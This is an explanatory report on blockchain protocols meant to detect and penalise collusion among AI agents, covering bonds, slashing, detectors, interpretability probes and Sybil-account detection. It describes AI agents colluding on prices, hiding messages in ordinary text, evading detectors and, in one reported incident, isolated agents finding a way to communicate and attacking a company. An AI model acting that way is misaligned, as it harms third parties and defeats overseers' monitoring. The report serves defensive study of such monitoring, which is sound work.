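# Detecting and penalising collusion among AI agents on a blockchain

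## What would such a protocol do, and why put it on a blockchain?

Parties collude when they are supposed to act independently but coordinate for their joint gain at others' expense. Companies do this by fixing prices, rigging bids or dividing up markets, which is typically illegal. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reviews evidence that AI systems can also collude. In one set of simulations it cites, simple learning programs competing on price settled on prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages.

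Some AI systems, usually built on language models, now act on their own and control accounts on blockchains. These systems are called agents here. A coalition is a group of agents that coordinate for joint gain at the expense of others, whether or not they have the same owner. A protocol against coalitions would require agents to lock up collateral, record what they do, search the record for signs of coordination and take collateral from those responsible. No protocol in operation appears to do all of this, but many of the larger blockchain networks already confiscate deposits from participants who break certain rules. Evidence about the other parts has to come from experiments with language-model agents and from the economics of cartels.

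### How agents come to hold accounts

A blockchain is a public log of transactions that a network of computers keeps jointly. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) compare it to a bulletin board in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3). Participants can add messages but cannot remove them, and every viewer sees the same finalized messages in the same order.

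Moving money out of an account requires signing the transaction with the account's private key, a secret number. The network checks the signature but not whether a person, a company or a program produced it, and opening an account requires no registration. A developer can therefore give an agent a key and software for sending transactions, so the agent can receive payments, spend them and post collateral.

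Payment methods for agents have followed. A protocol called x402 lets a program pay for a web service when requesting it, mostly in stablecoins, which are tokens pegged to the US dollar. Roberts (2026), in *The AI industry 'hates crypto people'*, reported in October that the internet company Cloudflare had released tools that let businesses charge agents in USDC, a stablecoin.

It is less clear how many agents operate this way. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, writes that autonomous software already executes financial transactions with no human involved. But The Defiant's trade-press report, *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence*, describes IC3 research that covered more than 1,900 projects and found no clear evidence of autonomous trading on most AI-agent platforms. Allen and colleagues also warn against reading too much into an agent's wallet. A wallet automates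 payments, so no human has to approve each one, but the operator can still shut down the servers on which the agent runs. For now, a protocol of this kind would probably police a small number of agents, most of them closely tied to a person or company.

### Contracts, bonds, validators and oracles

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds funds and executes its rules automatically. An agent can post a bond by locking collateral in a contract whose code releases it only under stated conditions. The protocol can take part or all of the bond after a fault, which is called slashing.

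Validators maintain the log. They post collateral, called stake, and vote on which blocks (batches of transactions) are valid. On Ethereum, the largest network that works this way, a validator that proposes two conflicting blocks loses some of its stake and its place among the validators. *Automated Penalty Institutions on Staked Blockchain Networks* (Alston, Bugge and Lehr, 2025) surveys such penalties across the largest networks and explains why designers write them down in advance. By design, a blockchain network has nobody with the authority of a firm's managers, who can watch an employee and decide on a bonus or a dismissal.

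A smart contract can read only data that is already on the blockchain. An oracle is a service that brings in outside facts, such as a share price or a flight delay. In a common design, each computer in a committee fetches the same fact separately, and a program combines their answers, sometimes after removing outliers. The method works as long as dishonest members stay below some fraction of the committee, for example a third, which makes the committee an obvious target for a coalition.

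### A market of 1,000 agents

In a hypothetical market, 1,000 agents sell shipping data. Buyers ask when a vessel will dock or how full a port is, and pay a few cents per answer in a stablecoin. Each seller posts its own price in the market's smart contract. To join, an agent locks a bond of $10,000, so the contract holds $10 million. The market runs on its own small blockchain, and 100 of the agents also post stake and serve as validators. Every hour the contract draws 21 agents at random to report the going rate for shipping a container from Shanghai to Rotterdam. It publishes the median of their reports, and insurance contracts on the same chain pay out according to that number.

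Sellers in this market can keep prices high. Suppose an answer costs 4 cents to produce and competition would bring the price to about 5 cents. If the 40 sellers that cover one busy port all keep charging 8 cents, buyers overpay by about 3 cents an answer. None of the 40 has broken the contract's rules, because each is free to choose its price.

If enough validators vote together, they can approve an invalid transaction or leave out a valid one. Omission is a particular danger here because a coalition of validators has an incentive to leave out accusations against itself.

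Reporters can agree to submit a false value. If eleven of the 21 submit the same number, it becomes the middle value whatever the other ten submit. A coalition that holds insurance contracts could push the published rate past the threshold at which the contracts pay out.

Such coordination may be explicit or tacit. Explicit collusion rests on an agreement or on messages, which can be hard to find. Idowu and colleagues cite studies in which language-model agents hid information inside ordinary-looking text. In tacit collusion, agents coordinate by watching and reacting to each other, with no agreement or messages. For example, one seller cuts its price to 6 cents, the others drop to 4 for a day, and the first goes back to 8. After a few such rounds, nobody cuts. Agents can learn this easily because quotes are public. Reporters would probably find it harder to settle on a false freight rate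 this way because the panel changes every hour, so a coalition of them would more likely have a common owner or a private channel.

Much coordination is harmless or useful. Sellers may adopt a common data format, split a long job between them, or all drop a faulty satellite feed in the same minute. Honest reporters agree because they are looking at the same freight market. Idowu and colleagues take their definition from economics: coordination becomes collusion when it departs from a rule or norm and wins an advantage at others' expense. The market's designer therefore has to state the norm before anyone can enforce it. A norm such as "sellers shall choose their prices independently" is far harder to check than "a validator shall not sign two conflicting blocks".

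### The stages of a case

The 40 sellers post a bond before anything has gone wrong, and the contract has to hold it long enough for somebody to find misconduct. Alston and colleagues describe a trade-off in how easily agents can withdraw. Agents who can withdraw at once can leave before they are penalised, but if they can hardly ever withdraw, they will come to treat the bond as a spent entry fee, and it will no longer give them a reason to behave. Ethereum makes departing validators wait in an exit queue, and a slashed validator keeps losing stake while it waits. Allen and colleagues note that the companies that issue the stablecoins USDC and USDT can freeze tokens, so the contract never fully controls a bond in either coin.

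While the market runs, the chain records every quote, sale, vote and report, signed by the account that made it. Idowu and colleagues would have platforms log much more, including messages between agents and what agents write to memory. Agents with separate owners have little reason to publish any of that, so the record of the 40 sellers consists mostly of prices and times.

A detector, the rule or model that turns recorded behaviour into an accusation, then searches the record. It may find an attributable fault, which is a breach provable from a participant's own signed messages. Or it may find only statistical evidence, which is a pattern more likely under collusion than under independent conduct but possible under both. An example would be forty sellers all charging 8 cents for six weeks while their costs fell. Every validator has to repeat every computation in a contract, and users pay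 for it, so a detector of any complexity would run off the blockchain and send its result in through an oracle, which means participants would have to trust one more party.

An accusation is a transaction that names the accounts, the period and the evidence. In this market the accuser locks a deposit as well and forfeits it if the accusation fails. Idowu and colleagues expect that agents could learn to file false reports against competitors, and that the work of checking them could overwhelm the system. A deposit is a crude guard against false reports, and it also deters honest accusers who are short of money.

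The accused agent then has a challenge window, say seven days, to answer before the accusation takes effect. A seller might show that its own supplier raised prices, or that it runs the same public pricing software as twenty other sellers. The window protects an agent only if its answer reaches the chain, so validators who can block messages could decide a case without voting on it.

If no answer succeeds, the contract deducts the penalty automatically. It need not deduct the whole bond at once. Idowu and colleagues propose graduated responses, in which a weak flag leads to closer scrutiny, a stronger one leads to an audit, and only high confidence leads to a sanction. The 40 sellers might first lose access to large orders. How much collateral they should lose later depends partly on how often the detector is wrong.

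Alston and colleagues report that few existing networks have an appeals process or a body outside the chain with some discretion over penalties. Transactions on a blockchain are final, and no operator can reverse a mistaken one. An appeal is therefore useful only if the contract holds the confiscated money for a while instead of destroying it or paying it out. Someone also needs the authority to hear the appeal, which brings back the discretion that automatic penalties are meant to avoid.

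### What the blockchain adds and what it leaves out

A company could run the same market on ordinary servers, holding the deposits, logging the prices and fining the sellers. It could also do things that a smart contract cannot, such as demand an agent's message logs or refund a mistaken fine. Allen and colleagues point out that agents can make automated payments without a blockchain. The reason to use one is distrust of the company. An operator that takes a percentage of sales earns more when prices are high, and nothing stops it from changing the rules or sparing a large customer.

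On a blockchain, buyers, sellers and accusers share one record that none of them can edit once a dispute has started. The collateral is in the contract before any misconduct occurs, so nobody has to sue an anonymous owner to collect. The penalty follows from the rule, so there is no official for a coalition to bribe or wear down. Allen and colleagues cite economic work that treats this as a form of commitment, in which a platform that gives up a decision to a public protocol can make promises its users would otherwise have no reason to believe. They add that agents respond less than people do to unwritten rules and threats to their reputation, so a market of agents needs explicit costs. That is plausible, but they argue it from the nature of the systems and do not measure it.

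Records of this kind do not show what an agent intended. Alston and colleagues observe that an attack and a software fault can produce the same conflicting signatures, and that pseudonymous validators leave little of the evidence a court would use to tell the two apart. Networks therefore penalise the act regardless of motive. This is tolerable for conflicting signatures because an honest operator can take precautions, and some firms that run validators advertise that they have never lost stake. The same reasoning does not extend to pricing, because no precaution guarantees that an honest seller's prices will never resemble its neighbours' prices.

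The chain also doesn't record private messages sent elsewhere. If the 40 sellers agreed on 8 cents in a chat on another service, the chain would record their prices but not the chat. Nor does a blockchain check whether claims about the world are true. Allen and colleagues write, in discussing AI-generated content, that it offers "integrity of claims, not verification of their truth". If eleven reporters post a false freight rate, the chain preserves it.

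The shared record also helps the coalition. A cartel has to watch its own members for cheating, and Idowu and colleagues list strong internal monitoring among the conditions for stable collusion. They note that in 2016 the European Commission had container shipping companies stop publishing non-binding statements about future prices, because the announcements let the companies signal to one another. A market that posts every quote immediately lets the 40 sellers see the same quotes as the detector. The contract could keep quotes sealed until a sale is complete, which would slow retaliation against a price-cutter, but it would still have to reveal them eventually for a detector to analyse them.

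### Four difficulties that human cartels pose less sharply

Idowu and colleagues sort the human defences against collusion into sanctions, leniency and whistleblowing, monitoring and auditing, market design, and governance, and they look for a counterpart to each among AI agents. The European truck cartel shows how some of these work together. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers 2.93 billion euros, while MAN, which had revealed the cartel, received full immunity and avoided a fine of around 1.2 billion euros. In the market of 1,000 agents, slashing would replace the fine, a reward for the seller that reports the other 39 would replace immunity, and the detector would replace the investigators. Sealed quotes are an example of market design, and a rule that nobody who runs agents may set the detector's thresholds is an example of governance. The mapping is conceptual,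 and the researchers acknowledge that they have not tested the full range of mechanisms in experiments. It is most useful to a designer where the comparison with human cartels fails.

Attribution is one of them. Investigators of a human cartel can trace a decision to particular people. If the 40 sellers run on the same language model, they may each arrive at 8 cents separately, and nobody can point to the part of the model or the stage of training that produced the result. Even a sound finding of coordination does not establish whether the model's developer, the firm that adapted it or the operator of the market should pay. A bond settles this roughly by charging whoever funded the account, without showing that this party was to blame.

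An agent can easily change its identity, because copying it takes little effort. Idowu and colleagues give the example of a developer who responds to a sanction against "Model A" by releasing "Model A.1", with one per cent of its parameters shifted and a clean reputation. Alston and colleagues describe the same weakness on staked networks, where pseudonymity makes it impossible to stop an expelled validator from returning, so the penalty has to make returning expensive. A bond handles this better than a reputation score, because the $10,000 is lost whatever name the agent takes next. It is less effective against Sybil accounts, which are many accounts that one party controls and presents as independent. An owner who runs all 40 sellers can post 40 bonds and still appear to be 40 separate owners.

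Collusion is hard to distinguish from legitimate cooperation because a detector needs a baseline of competitive behaviour, and a new kind of market has no history from which to build one. Nobody could say on the first day what 1,000 honest agents would charge for shipping data. A strict detector would punish sellers whose prices were similar only because they faced the same costs. Idowu and colleagues also warn that agents could become so cautious that they give up the efficient cooperation buyers want.

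Agents that lose collateral over one pattern can also learn to evade detection by adding noise to their prices or taking turns as the expensive seller. Idowu and colleagues recommend random audits, so that agents cannot time their good behaviour to the scrutiny they expect. A public blockchain makes evasion easier in one respect, because anyone can inspect contract code and data by default. A coalition could copy a detector that runs on the chain and test its own prices against the copy as often as it liked. Keeping the detector secret would slow the coalition down, but honest agents would then have to put up $10,000 each against a rule they cannot read.

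## Which signs of collusion can a blockchain prove, and which can it only suggest?

A smart contract can confiscate a bond without relying on anyone's judgement only if its own code can prove the breach. In the market of 1,000 agents, code can prove some breaches by validators, but generally not by sellers who keep prices high. Evidence of collusion falls into three classes, depending on who can check it.

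### Three classes of evidence

Attributable faults are the easiest to punish. If one of the market's validators signs votes for two conflicting blocks, the signatures alone prove the fault, because the rules never allow a validator to sign both. Every computer that checks the two votes gets the same result, so the contract can deduct the penalty at once.

Outside observers can check some facts that the chain cannot compute. Suppose the 21 reporters publish a freight rate of $9,000 on a day when every broker quotes about $2,000. Anyone who calls a broker can tell that the figure is false. The contract holds only 21 signed numbers, so an oracle or a committee has to supply that information, and the penalty is then only as reliable as that source. A reporter that submitted $9,000 would have little defence, while one that submitted $2,200 could argue that it had asked different brokers.

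Statistical evidence may not prove collusion even when the contract holds all the data. If 40 sellers raise and lower their prices together for six weeks, anyone can compute the correlation exactly from the public record. But honest sellers with the same costs could produce the same correlation, and an automatic penalty would punish them too.

Statistics can limit how often this happens, on one condition. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, describe a method for detectors that test the same agents again and again. Applied to the sellers, the detector would divide the probability of each week's prices under collusion by their probability under honest competition, given the earlier weeks, and multiply the weekly ratios together. If the sellers are honest, this running product, Λ, has an expected value of 1 at every step.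 A theorem called Ville's inequality then gives, for any error rate α:

P(Λ ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

A protocol that accused a particular group only when Λ reached 100 would have at most a 1 per cent chance of wrongly accusing that group, however long it monitored the group. Running a new test every week, each with a 1 per cent error rate, would probably flag honest sellers eventually.

The test requires a baseline of honest prices, which a new market lacks. Nobody knows beforehand which sellers to test, either, and forty sellers can form about a trillion groups of two or more. Rose and colleagues note that the strict guarantee no longer holds if the detector just picks the group with the highest ratio.

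### How a proof of double signing reaches the contract

Automatic penalties therefore work best for attributable faults. *Bringing Slashing to Solana*, a report by the Solana service provider Helius, likewise says that misbehaviour must be verifiable and unambiguous to be slashed automatically. A validator that deliberately produces its blocks slowly is much harder to punish.

Solana has long relied on people to organise any response to misconduct. Two proposals, called Solana Improvement Documents (SIMDs), would automate that response in stages. SIMD-0204 sets up a program that checks and records evidence. St. John (2024), writing for Anza, the developer of Solana's main validator software, presented this program in *SIMD-0204* as the first step towards slashing. SIMD-0212 would add the penalties.

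Solana's slashing program starts with duplicate blocks. Solana assigns each time slot to one validator, called the leader. A leader breaks the rules if it signs two versions of its slot's block. Blocks travel across the network in signed fragments called shreds. Anyone who receives two conflicting shreds can copy both into an account on the chain and send a transaction that points the slashing program to them. The program checks that the shreds belong to the same slot, that they conflict, and that the same validator signed both. If no one has already reported that validator for that slot, the program writes the result to a public account.

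One honest reporter is enough, but it has to report within an epoch, which lasts 432,000 slots, or about two days at 400 milliseconds a slot. Solana's developers plan to cut slots to 200 milliseconds, which would halve that time if the number of slots in an epoch stays the same.

A valid signature identifies a key, but the protocol still has to link that key to money. Solana's leader schedule used to list each validator's identity address, while the stake was tied to a separate vote account. Another proposal, SIMD-0180, changes the schedule to use the vote account, so that a proof leads directly to the stake. The market of 1,000 agents would likewise need to link each agent's key to its money when the agent joins.

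Some duplicate blocks are accidents. In September 2022 a Solana validator's main machine and its backup ran at the same time under one identity and produced duplicate blocks, which triggered a network outage. SIMD-0212 allows for accidents by making small incidents free. Under the draft formula, the fraction of stake that each offender loses is

(3 × max(0, V − L))²

where V is the share of all stake involved in violations and L is a tolerance line, currently about 1 per cent. If validators with 10 per cent of the stake broke the voting rules together, each would lose 7.3 per cent of its stake. The stated aim is to take everything once more than a third of the stake is involved. Duplicate blocks count ten times as heavily as voting violations, so on that weighting a lone validator with 1 per cent of the stake would also lose 7.3 per cent for one.

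Solana's slashing penalties are not in force. *SIMD-0212* (St. John, 2025) would subtract stake at the end of an epoch, but would need a governance vote first. In mid-2026 Everstake, a staking company, still described slashing on Solana as a proposal with no final amounts. Penalties for conflicting votes will take longer because they depend on a new voting system called Alpenglow. A validator might commit a fault under Alpenglow by signing both a vote for a block and a vote to skip its slot. Helius reported in August 2026 that Alpenglow was feature-complete, with activation planned for the next software release.

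### What the chain does not record

The blockchain doesn't record private messages between the sellers, and agents may send them through channels that nobody intended. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* describes a July 2026 incident investigated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

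Transactions normally wait in a public queue, where anyone can see them before a validator puts them in a block, but a user can also send one through a private relay directly to the block's producer. *On-Chain Decentralized Learning and Cost-Effective Inference for DeFi Attack Mitigation*, by Alhaidari, Palanisamy and Krishnamurthy, points out that monitors watching the public queue do not see such a transaction in advance. If the producer includes it, everyone can read it afterwards, but the record does not show who knew about it earlier. Suppose a validator tells the other 39 sellers about one seller's price cut before it takes effect. They could respond in the same block, and the chain would show only that 40 prices changed at once.

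The chain also does not record the reasoning inside an agent's model. An agent would post the same quote if it kept its price at 8 cents because its costs rose or because it expected the others to punish a cut.

### Detecting collusion inside the models

Rose and colleagues looked for signs of collusion in models' activations, the lists of numbers that a language model's layers produce as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier that learns which activations accompany a particular behaviour. They trained probes on simulated committee meetings in which some agents had instructions to collude, then combined the scores across each group, for example by checking whether a few agents scored differently from the rest.

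The researchers tested the probes on different tasks without retraining them. In one, a blackjack game, an agent counts cards and tips off a partner through ordinary table talk, using a code the two invent beforehand. The researchers used four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best method for each model had an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00, where guessing would score 0.5. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen colluding game gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one.

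Reading the table talk worked much less well. Carissa Cullen, who co-leads the project, told Oxford Engineering that Claude Sonnet 5, a language model the team used as a judge, marked every run as collusion when told to look for suspicious behaviour. Rose and colleagues report that a Claude Sonnet judge detected only 11 of 20 colluding runs, even when given examples from the probes' training data.

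The probes worked less well when agents colluded without being instructed to, transferring only partially to test environments that other researchers had built to study such collusion. Yet these are the cases where text monitoring most needs to be supplemented, because agents may not put their coordination into words. In one environment, they did so in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. Sellers whose prices drift up to 8 cents as they watch one another would be another example of uninstructed collusion.

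Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, give a reason for the weakness. In the training data, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction, whatever the agent then decided. They built a benchmark that includes agents who receive the same instruction and refuse it. The published type of probe could not tell these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). A probe trained with refusers among the honest examples separated the two groups with a perfect score of 1.00, but this fell to 0.61 once they removed the instruction and private messages from the text.

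They also found that a detector can look better than it is if it is tested after a committee has voted. At that point, a rule that flags any vote for the colluders' preferred option scores 0.990 without examining any model's internals, but the same rule detects nothing before the vote.

The decision to collude seems to leave some trace. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical prompts, let each one choose whether to join, and trained a probe on those choices. The probe scored 0.73 with the instruction removed. When used to monitor whole groups, it caught 45 per cent of collusion attempts at a threshold that allowed one false alarm per hundred honest episodes. That might justify a closer look at the sellers, but it is weak evidence for taking $10,000 from each of them.

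Probes also require access to a model's activations. A model's developer has that access, as does anyone who runs an open-weight model, but the market's contract does not. A seller that rents a closed model over the internet cannot supply its activations. A seller that runs an open model could submit activations from an innocent conversation, so the protocol would need a way to confirm that they came from the run that set the price. For now, probes look more useful to a company that monitors its own agents than to a market of strangers.

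### Where a detector can run

There must be a reason to trust a detector's output before a contract acts on it, whatever data the detector reads. Alhaidari and colleagues measured what it costs to put a whole detector on the chain. Their 2025 framework screens transactions for attempts to exploit flaws in financial contracts, using data from 298 real attacks that caused $3.74 billion in losses. A collusion detector would incur the same charges for computation, although the framework was not designed to find collusion.

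| Where the detector runs | Cost | Delay | What users have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the contract | $0.18 to $1.77 per check for three of the framework's models on Ethereum | Until the transaction enters a block | The chain's validators |
| Off-chain, with a challenge window | An ordinary server, plus a fee to post the result | The length of the window | At least one watcher that reruns the check and objects to errors |
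| In secure hardware | A server with a suitable chip | Close to that of an ordinary server | The chip's maker and the chip's security |
| Off-chain, with a cryptographic proof | Heavy computation for all but small models | Up to about an hour for a small language model | The proof system and its software |

The framework's models need little computation because they examine one transaction at a time, using seven features such as the sender and the function called. Ethereum measures computation in units called gas, and Alhaidari and colleagues put the limit for a block at about 30 million. Their check uses 506,397 gas and costs $1.77. A pricing detector must process much more data. Comparing six weeks of hourly prices for every pair among 40 sellers takes about 786,000 multiply-and-add steps. At the framework's estimate of 124 gas per step, that is about 97 million gas, which would fill more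 than three blocks.

Running the detector off-chain avoids this expense. Alhaidari and colleagues also let any computer that follows the blockchain run the stored model without sending a transaction, which takes about 68 milliseconds and incurs no fees. The contract does not receive the result, so somebody would have to post it, and others could rerun the public model during the challenge window. If they disagreed, the contract could check just the disputed step. This arrangement needs a watcher willing to run the model, and it cannot keep the detector secret from the sellers.

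Secure hardware could keep the detector secret. The chip isolates a program from the machine's owner and signs a statement identifying the code it ran. The detector could also read private message logs if the agents' owners agreed to supply them. But researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such chips, and $10 million in bonds gives a coalition good reason to attempt the same.

A cryptographic proof can also show that a model produced a particular result without revealing the model, but this takes a lot of computation. Alhaidari and colleagues cite earlier work in which proofs for a reduced version of GPT-2, a small and old language model, needed up to a terabyte of memory and took nearly an hour. An hour would hardly matter in a case that took six weeks to build, and a simple price comparison should be far easier to prove than a language model's output.

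All of these methods prove that the detector ran as specified, but not that agents colluded. In tests by Alhaidari and colleagues, about 81 per cent of the transactions flagged by their most precise neural network were real attacks. The rest were legitimate, even though the contract could have verified every step of the computation that flagged them.

### Getting the penalty through in time

Even with sound evidence, a contract can't take a bond that the accused has already withdrawn. Solana sets its leader schedule from a record of stake taken an epoch earlier. Helius describes how a validator could deactivate its stake, withdraw it at the start of the next epoch, and still produce blocks in that epoch. If it signed duplicate blocks then, the network would have no stake to take. The fix under discussion would hold stake deactivated in epoch N until the start of epoch N+3, adding about two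 to four days to the wait. Detecting a pricing pattern takes longer. If the 40 sellers' detector needs six weeks of quotes and the accused have seven days to answer, the contract has to hold bonds for at least seven weeks after the first suspicious quote.

A locked bond is still not enough if the coalition controls the chain. Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026) point out in *Too Late to Slash* that a penalty is itself a transaction. It takes effect only when validators include it in a finalised block, and the validators who decide whether to include it may be the ones it targets.

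Chung and Liu-Zhang construct a way for validators to find accomplices without putting their stake at risk. The usual argument for slashing assumes this is impossible because a validator would first have to sign conflicting blocks. In their construction, validators instead register their willingness to attack in a public contract, which the ordinary double-signing rule does not penalise. After a deadline, the contract adds up the registered voting weight and compares it with what they call the monopoly threshold, the smallest weight that lets a coalition finalise two conflicting blocks and also decide which transactions enter the chain. If the total is below the threshold, the attack does not go ahead and nobody loses any stake. If it meets or exceeds the threshold, the members sign both blocks, keep every slashing transaction off the chain and withdraw their stake.

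In the model, a member gains ε from a successful attack, for instance by spending the same money twice, and loses its stake if a penalty goes through or if it fails to withdraw in time. When all willing validators follow the plan, each receives zero if too few register and ε if enough do, and none can do better by departing from it alone. This holds for any positive ε, however large the stake, even though validators do not know beforehand who else will join.

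The result depends on strong assumptions. The coalition has to reach the monopoly threshold, which takes more power than breaking the chain's agreement. If a block needs votes from two-thirds of the stake and all stakes are equal, 67 of the market's 100 validators would be enough. The model also assumes that registrations and withdrawals go through on time, that fees are zero, and that the attack does not reduce the value of the attackers' tokens. It does not predict that validators will attack, because one validator below the threshold gains nothing by registering if nobody else does.

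Two repairs fail within the same model. Paying members to report one another fails because the coalition can require each member to post a deposit, which the member loses if anyone in the group is slashed. If the total reward for reporting any one validator were $100, a member of a market with 100 validators could earn at most $9,900 by reporting the other 99, so a $9,900 deposit would cover the gain. Punishing registration itself fails because members would register through fresh, anonymous accounts, and a rule that never penalises honest validators could not link those accounts to them.

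According to Chung and Liu-Zhang, the remaining option is social slashing, in which an authority outside the protocol imposes the penalty. The penalty could come from a court, a governance vote, or users who agree to continue from a copy of the chain that removes the attackers' stake. The market could also keep its bonds on a larger blockchain with different validators, where the market's own 100 validators could not block the penalty, although someone would still have to submit the evidence to that blockchain.

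## How can a protocol tell that many accounts belong to one group?

Blockchain records identify accounts but not their owners. If 40 seller accounts all charge 8 cents for six weeks, they may belong to 40 companies that learned to match one another's prices, or to one company. A single owner is hard to spot because opening another account costs almost nothing.

### Why cheap accounts defeat per-account rules

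If the market of 1,000 agents had set its bond at $10 instead of $10,000, an owner with $3,000 could run 300 of the accounts under different names. A rule that no seller may take more than 1 per cent of the orders would not restrain this owner, because the 300 accounts together could take all of them. The random draw of reporters would also offer less protection. The owner would hold at least 11 of the 21 seats on about one panel in 40, which is roughly once every other day if the panel changes every hour. If the contract took one account's $10, the owner would abandon that account and open another.

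If each account must post a $10,000 bond, an owner with 300 accounts needs $3 million. The owner gets the money back if nobody catches the collusion, so at 5 per cent interest the accounts cost about $150,000 a year to keep. The bond therefore makes it expensive to split into many accounts, but it doesn't reveal that the accounts have the same owner.

### Four signals that link accounts

Most practical experience of identifying accounts with the same owner comes from airdrops, in which a project gives free tokens to its past users. Some people open thousands of accounts to collect more than their share, and analysts look for connections between those accounts.

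Protocols often start by tracing where each account's first funds came from. A new account normally needs some of the chain's currency to pay fees, so another account has to fund it first. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this to study the accounts that post ratings under ERC-8004, a standard for listing AI agents on a blockchain. It traces each rater's first funder, then that funder's first funder, and so on back to a root, and groups raters with the same root, even if they are on different blockchains.

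Transfers between the accounts are another signal, because an owner has to collect earnings and top up accounts that run low. *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops* (2022) used data from Hop, a service for moving tokens between blockchains, to search for regular patterns in such transfers. An example would be 40 accounts that each pass the same sum to the next.

Timing can also reveal that accounts share an owner. A script that runs 40 accounts tends to run them together or at fixed intervals. Polk, in *Linea Airdrop Sybil Detection*, describes how the analytics company Nansen compared accounts on Linea, a network connected to Ethereum. In the example given, the linked accounts transacted with the same counterparties in matching amounts at matching times.

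Analysts also compare the order of each account's actions. In Xiong and colleagues' data, one operator funded 80 accounts through a single contract. Each account gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of the accounts then became inactive. Fifty-six accounts had identical histories, consisting only of eight transactions and ten ratings in a row. Independent customers seem unlikely to produce this pattern.

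*Fighting Sybils in Airdrops* treats similar activity as a sign that one party may control the accounts, and regular transfers as support for that suspicion. The transfers add less support if they have the same cause as the similar activity.

### Five accounts with two explanations

Suppose accounts A to E join the market on the same day. The chain shows that address H funded all five and that they all send their earnings to address K.

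| What the chain shows | If one owner runs all five | If five strangers run them |
|---|---|---|
| H sends each account its first $10,050 within the same ten minutes | H is the owner's wallet | H is an exchange's payout wallet, which sends withdrawals in batches |
| Each account locks its bond, registers and quotes 8 cents, in that order | The owner's script does this | All five use the same wallet service and its standard set-up |
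| Each account updates its price at 9 a.m. | The script runs at 9 a.m. | The service's default is 9 a.m. |
| Each account sends its earnings to K on Friday | K is the owner's savings account | K belongs to the wallet service, which credits each customer in its own books |

A graph of who paid whom has the same ten links whether the accounts belong to one group or to strangers. All four signals are present in both cases, but the strangers' signals come from two ordinary choices: which exchange and which wallet service to use. A detector that counted the signals as four independent pieces of evidence would greatly overestimate the chance that the accounts belong to one group.

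The exchange and the wallet service hold the records that would show whether the accounts have one owner or many, but neither publishes them. An analyst who knows that H belongs to an exchange can ignore the links through it, so that unrelated customers aren't grouped together. But an owner who knows this can fund 40 accounts through 40 separate withdrawals, making them hard to distinguish from the accounts of the exchange's other customers.

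Shared services of this kind already exist for agents. Xiong and colleagues found an account associated with Nookplot, an agent platform, that had received 6,975 agent identities and passed 6,909 of them to different addresses. They point out that a platform can register and hand out identities without operating the agents.

### LayerZero's search for false users

LayerZero, a protocol that carries messages between blockchains, ran a very large search for Sybil accounts before its 2024 airdrop. Almost 6 million addresses had used the protocol. *Addressing Sybil Activity* (Mitch, 2024), posted on LayerZero's website on 3 May, gave owners of Sybil accounts 14 days to report themselves. Those who did would keep 15 per cent of their intended tokens. Owners whom LayerZero identified later would get nothing, and members of the public could earn 10 per cent of a Sybil account's tokens by exposing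 it.

An owner who cared only about the tokens gained by confessing only if the chance of detection was above 85 per cent. Owners nevertheless reported up to 100,000 addresses in the first ten days, according to a post by LayerZero's chief executive, Bryan Pellegrino, quoted in ForkLog (2024). Some may have been honest users who expected to be flagged by mistake, since they too had to choose between keeping 15 per cent of their tokens and risking them all.

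LayerZero's own analysis first identified more than 2 million potential Sybil addresses. The team then tightened its criteria to protect legitimate users, which removed more than half of the addresses before the public could dispute any of them, and published a preliminary list of about 800,000 (Qureshi, *LayerZero Labs Identifies 800,000 Potential Sybil Addresses in Public List*).

The public reports brought more disputes. CoinMarketCap's *LayerZero Labs pauses sybil reporting warzone for highly anticipated airdrop* counts over 3,000 reports and 30,000 appeals. Some users complained of knowingly false accusations and tried to have the accusers' accounts removed from GitHub, where the reports were filed. According to ForkLog, somebody soon registered a new account and published a new list from it, so false accusers also benefited from accounts being easy to create. Pellegrino proposed a deposit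 of about $60 per report. According to Coinlive's *LayerZero witch hunt concludes*, he also said that the list might contain false positives and asked for data on them.

In the end, 1.28 million addresses qualified for tokens. Pellegrino put the number engaged in Sybil activity at roughly 1 million and said that almost 10 million tokens would go back to other users, according to The Defiant's *LayerZero announces 1.28 million wallets are eligible airdrop*. None of these figures is an error rate. The 30,000 appeals don't give one either, because people with hundreds of false accounts had as much reason to appeal as honest users.

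LayerZero probably faced a lot of real abuse. The Block's *LayerZero's ZRO token faces mixed reactions as sybil crackdown continues* (2024) reports that daily messages fell from 348,000, the day before LayerZero finalised its list of past users, to 31,000 in mid-June, and attributes the fall to Sybil accounts leaving. But traffic returned to 300,000 about a week later, which makes the drop harder to interpret.

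Two features of the campaign would cause problems in the market of 1,000 agents. LayerZero's examples of Sybil activity included using certain applications popular with airdrop hunters, but a person with one account might also use them, so this isn't evidence of common ownership. Public reports also had to cover at least 20 addresses, which was a sensible way to avoid petty accusations, but 15 accounts would be enough to control a small port served by 15 sellers. A wrong flag would also do more harm in the market, where a seller could lose its bond and not just a gift of tokens.

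### Gitcoin's discount for donors who behave alike

Gitcoin, which funds open-source software and similar projects, tries to limit what Sybil accounts can gain. It distributes a pool of money by quadratic funding, a formula that favours projects with many small donors. If donors give c₁ to cₙ, the project's match, before Gitcoin scales it to fit the pool, is

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)² − (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

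A donor who gives $100 from one account attracts no matching funds, but splitting the same $100 among 100 accounts attracts $9,900. Gitcoin's *Leveling the Field* describes a real funding round in which the project Crypto Babes Club had 207 donors. Their accounts were created around the same time, gave similar amounts and donated to no other project.

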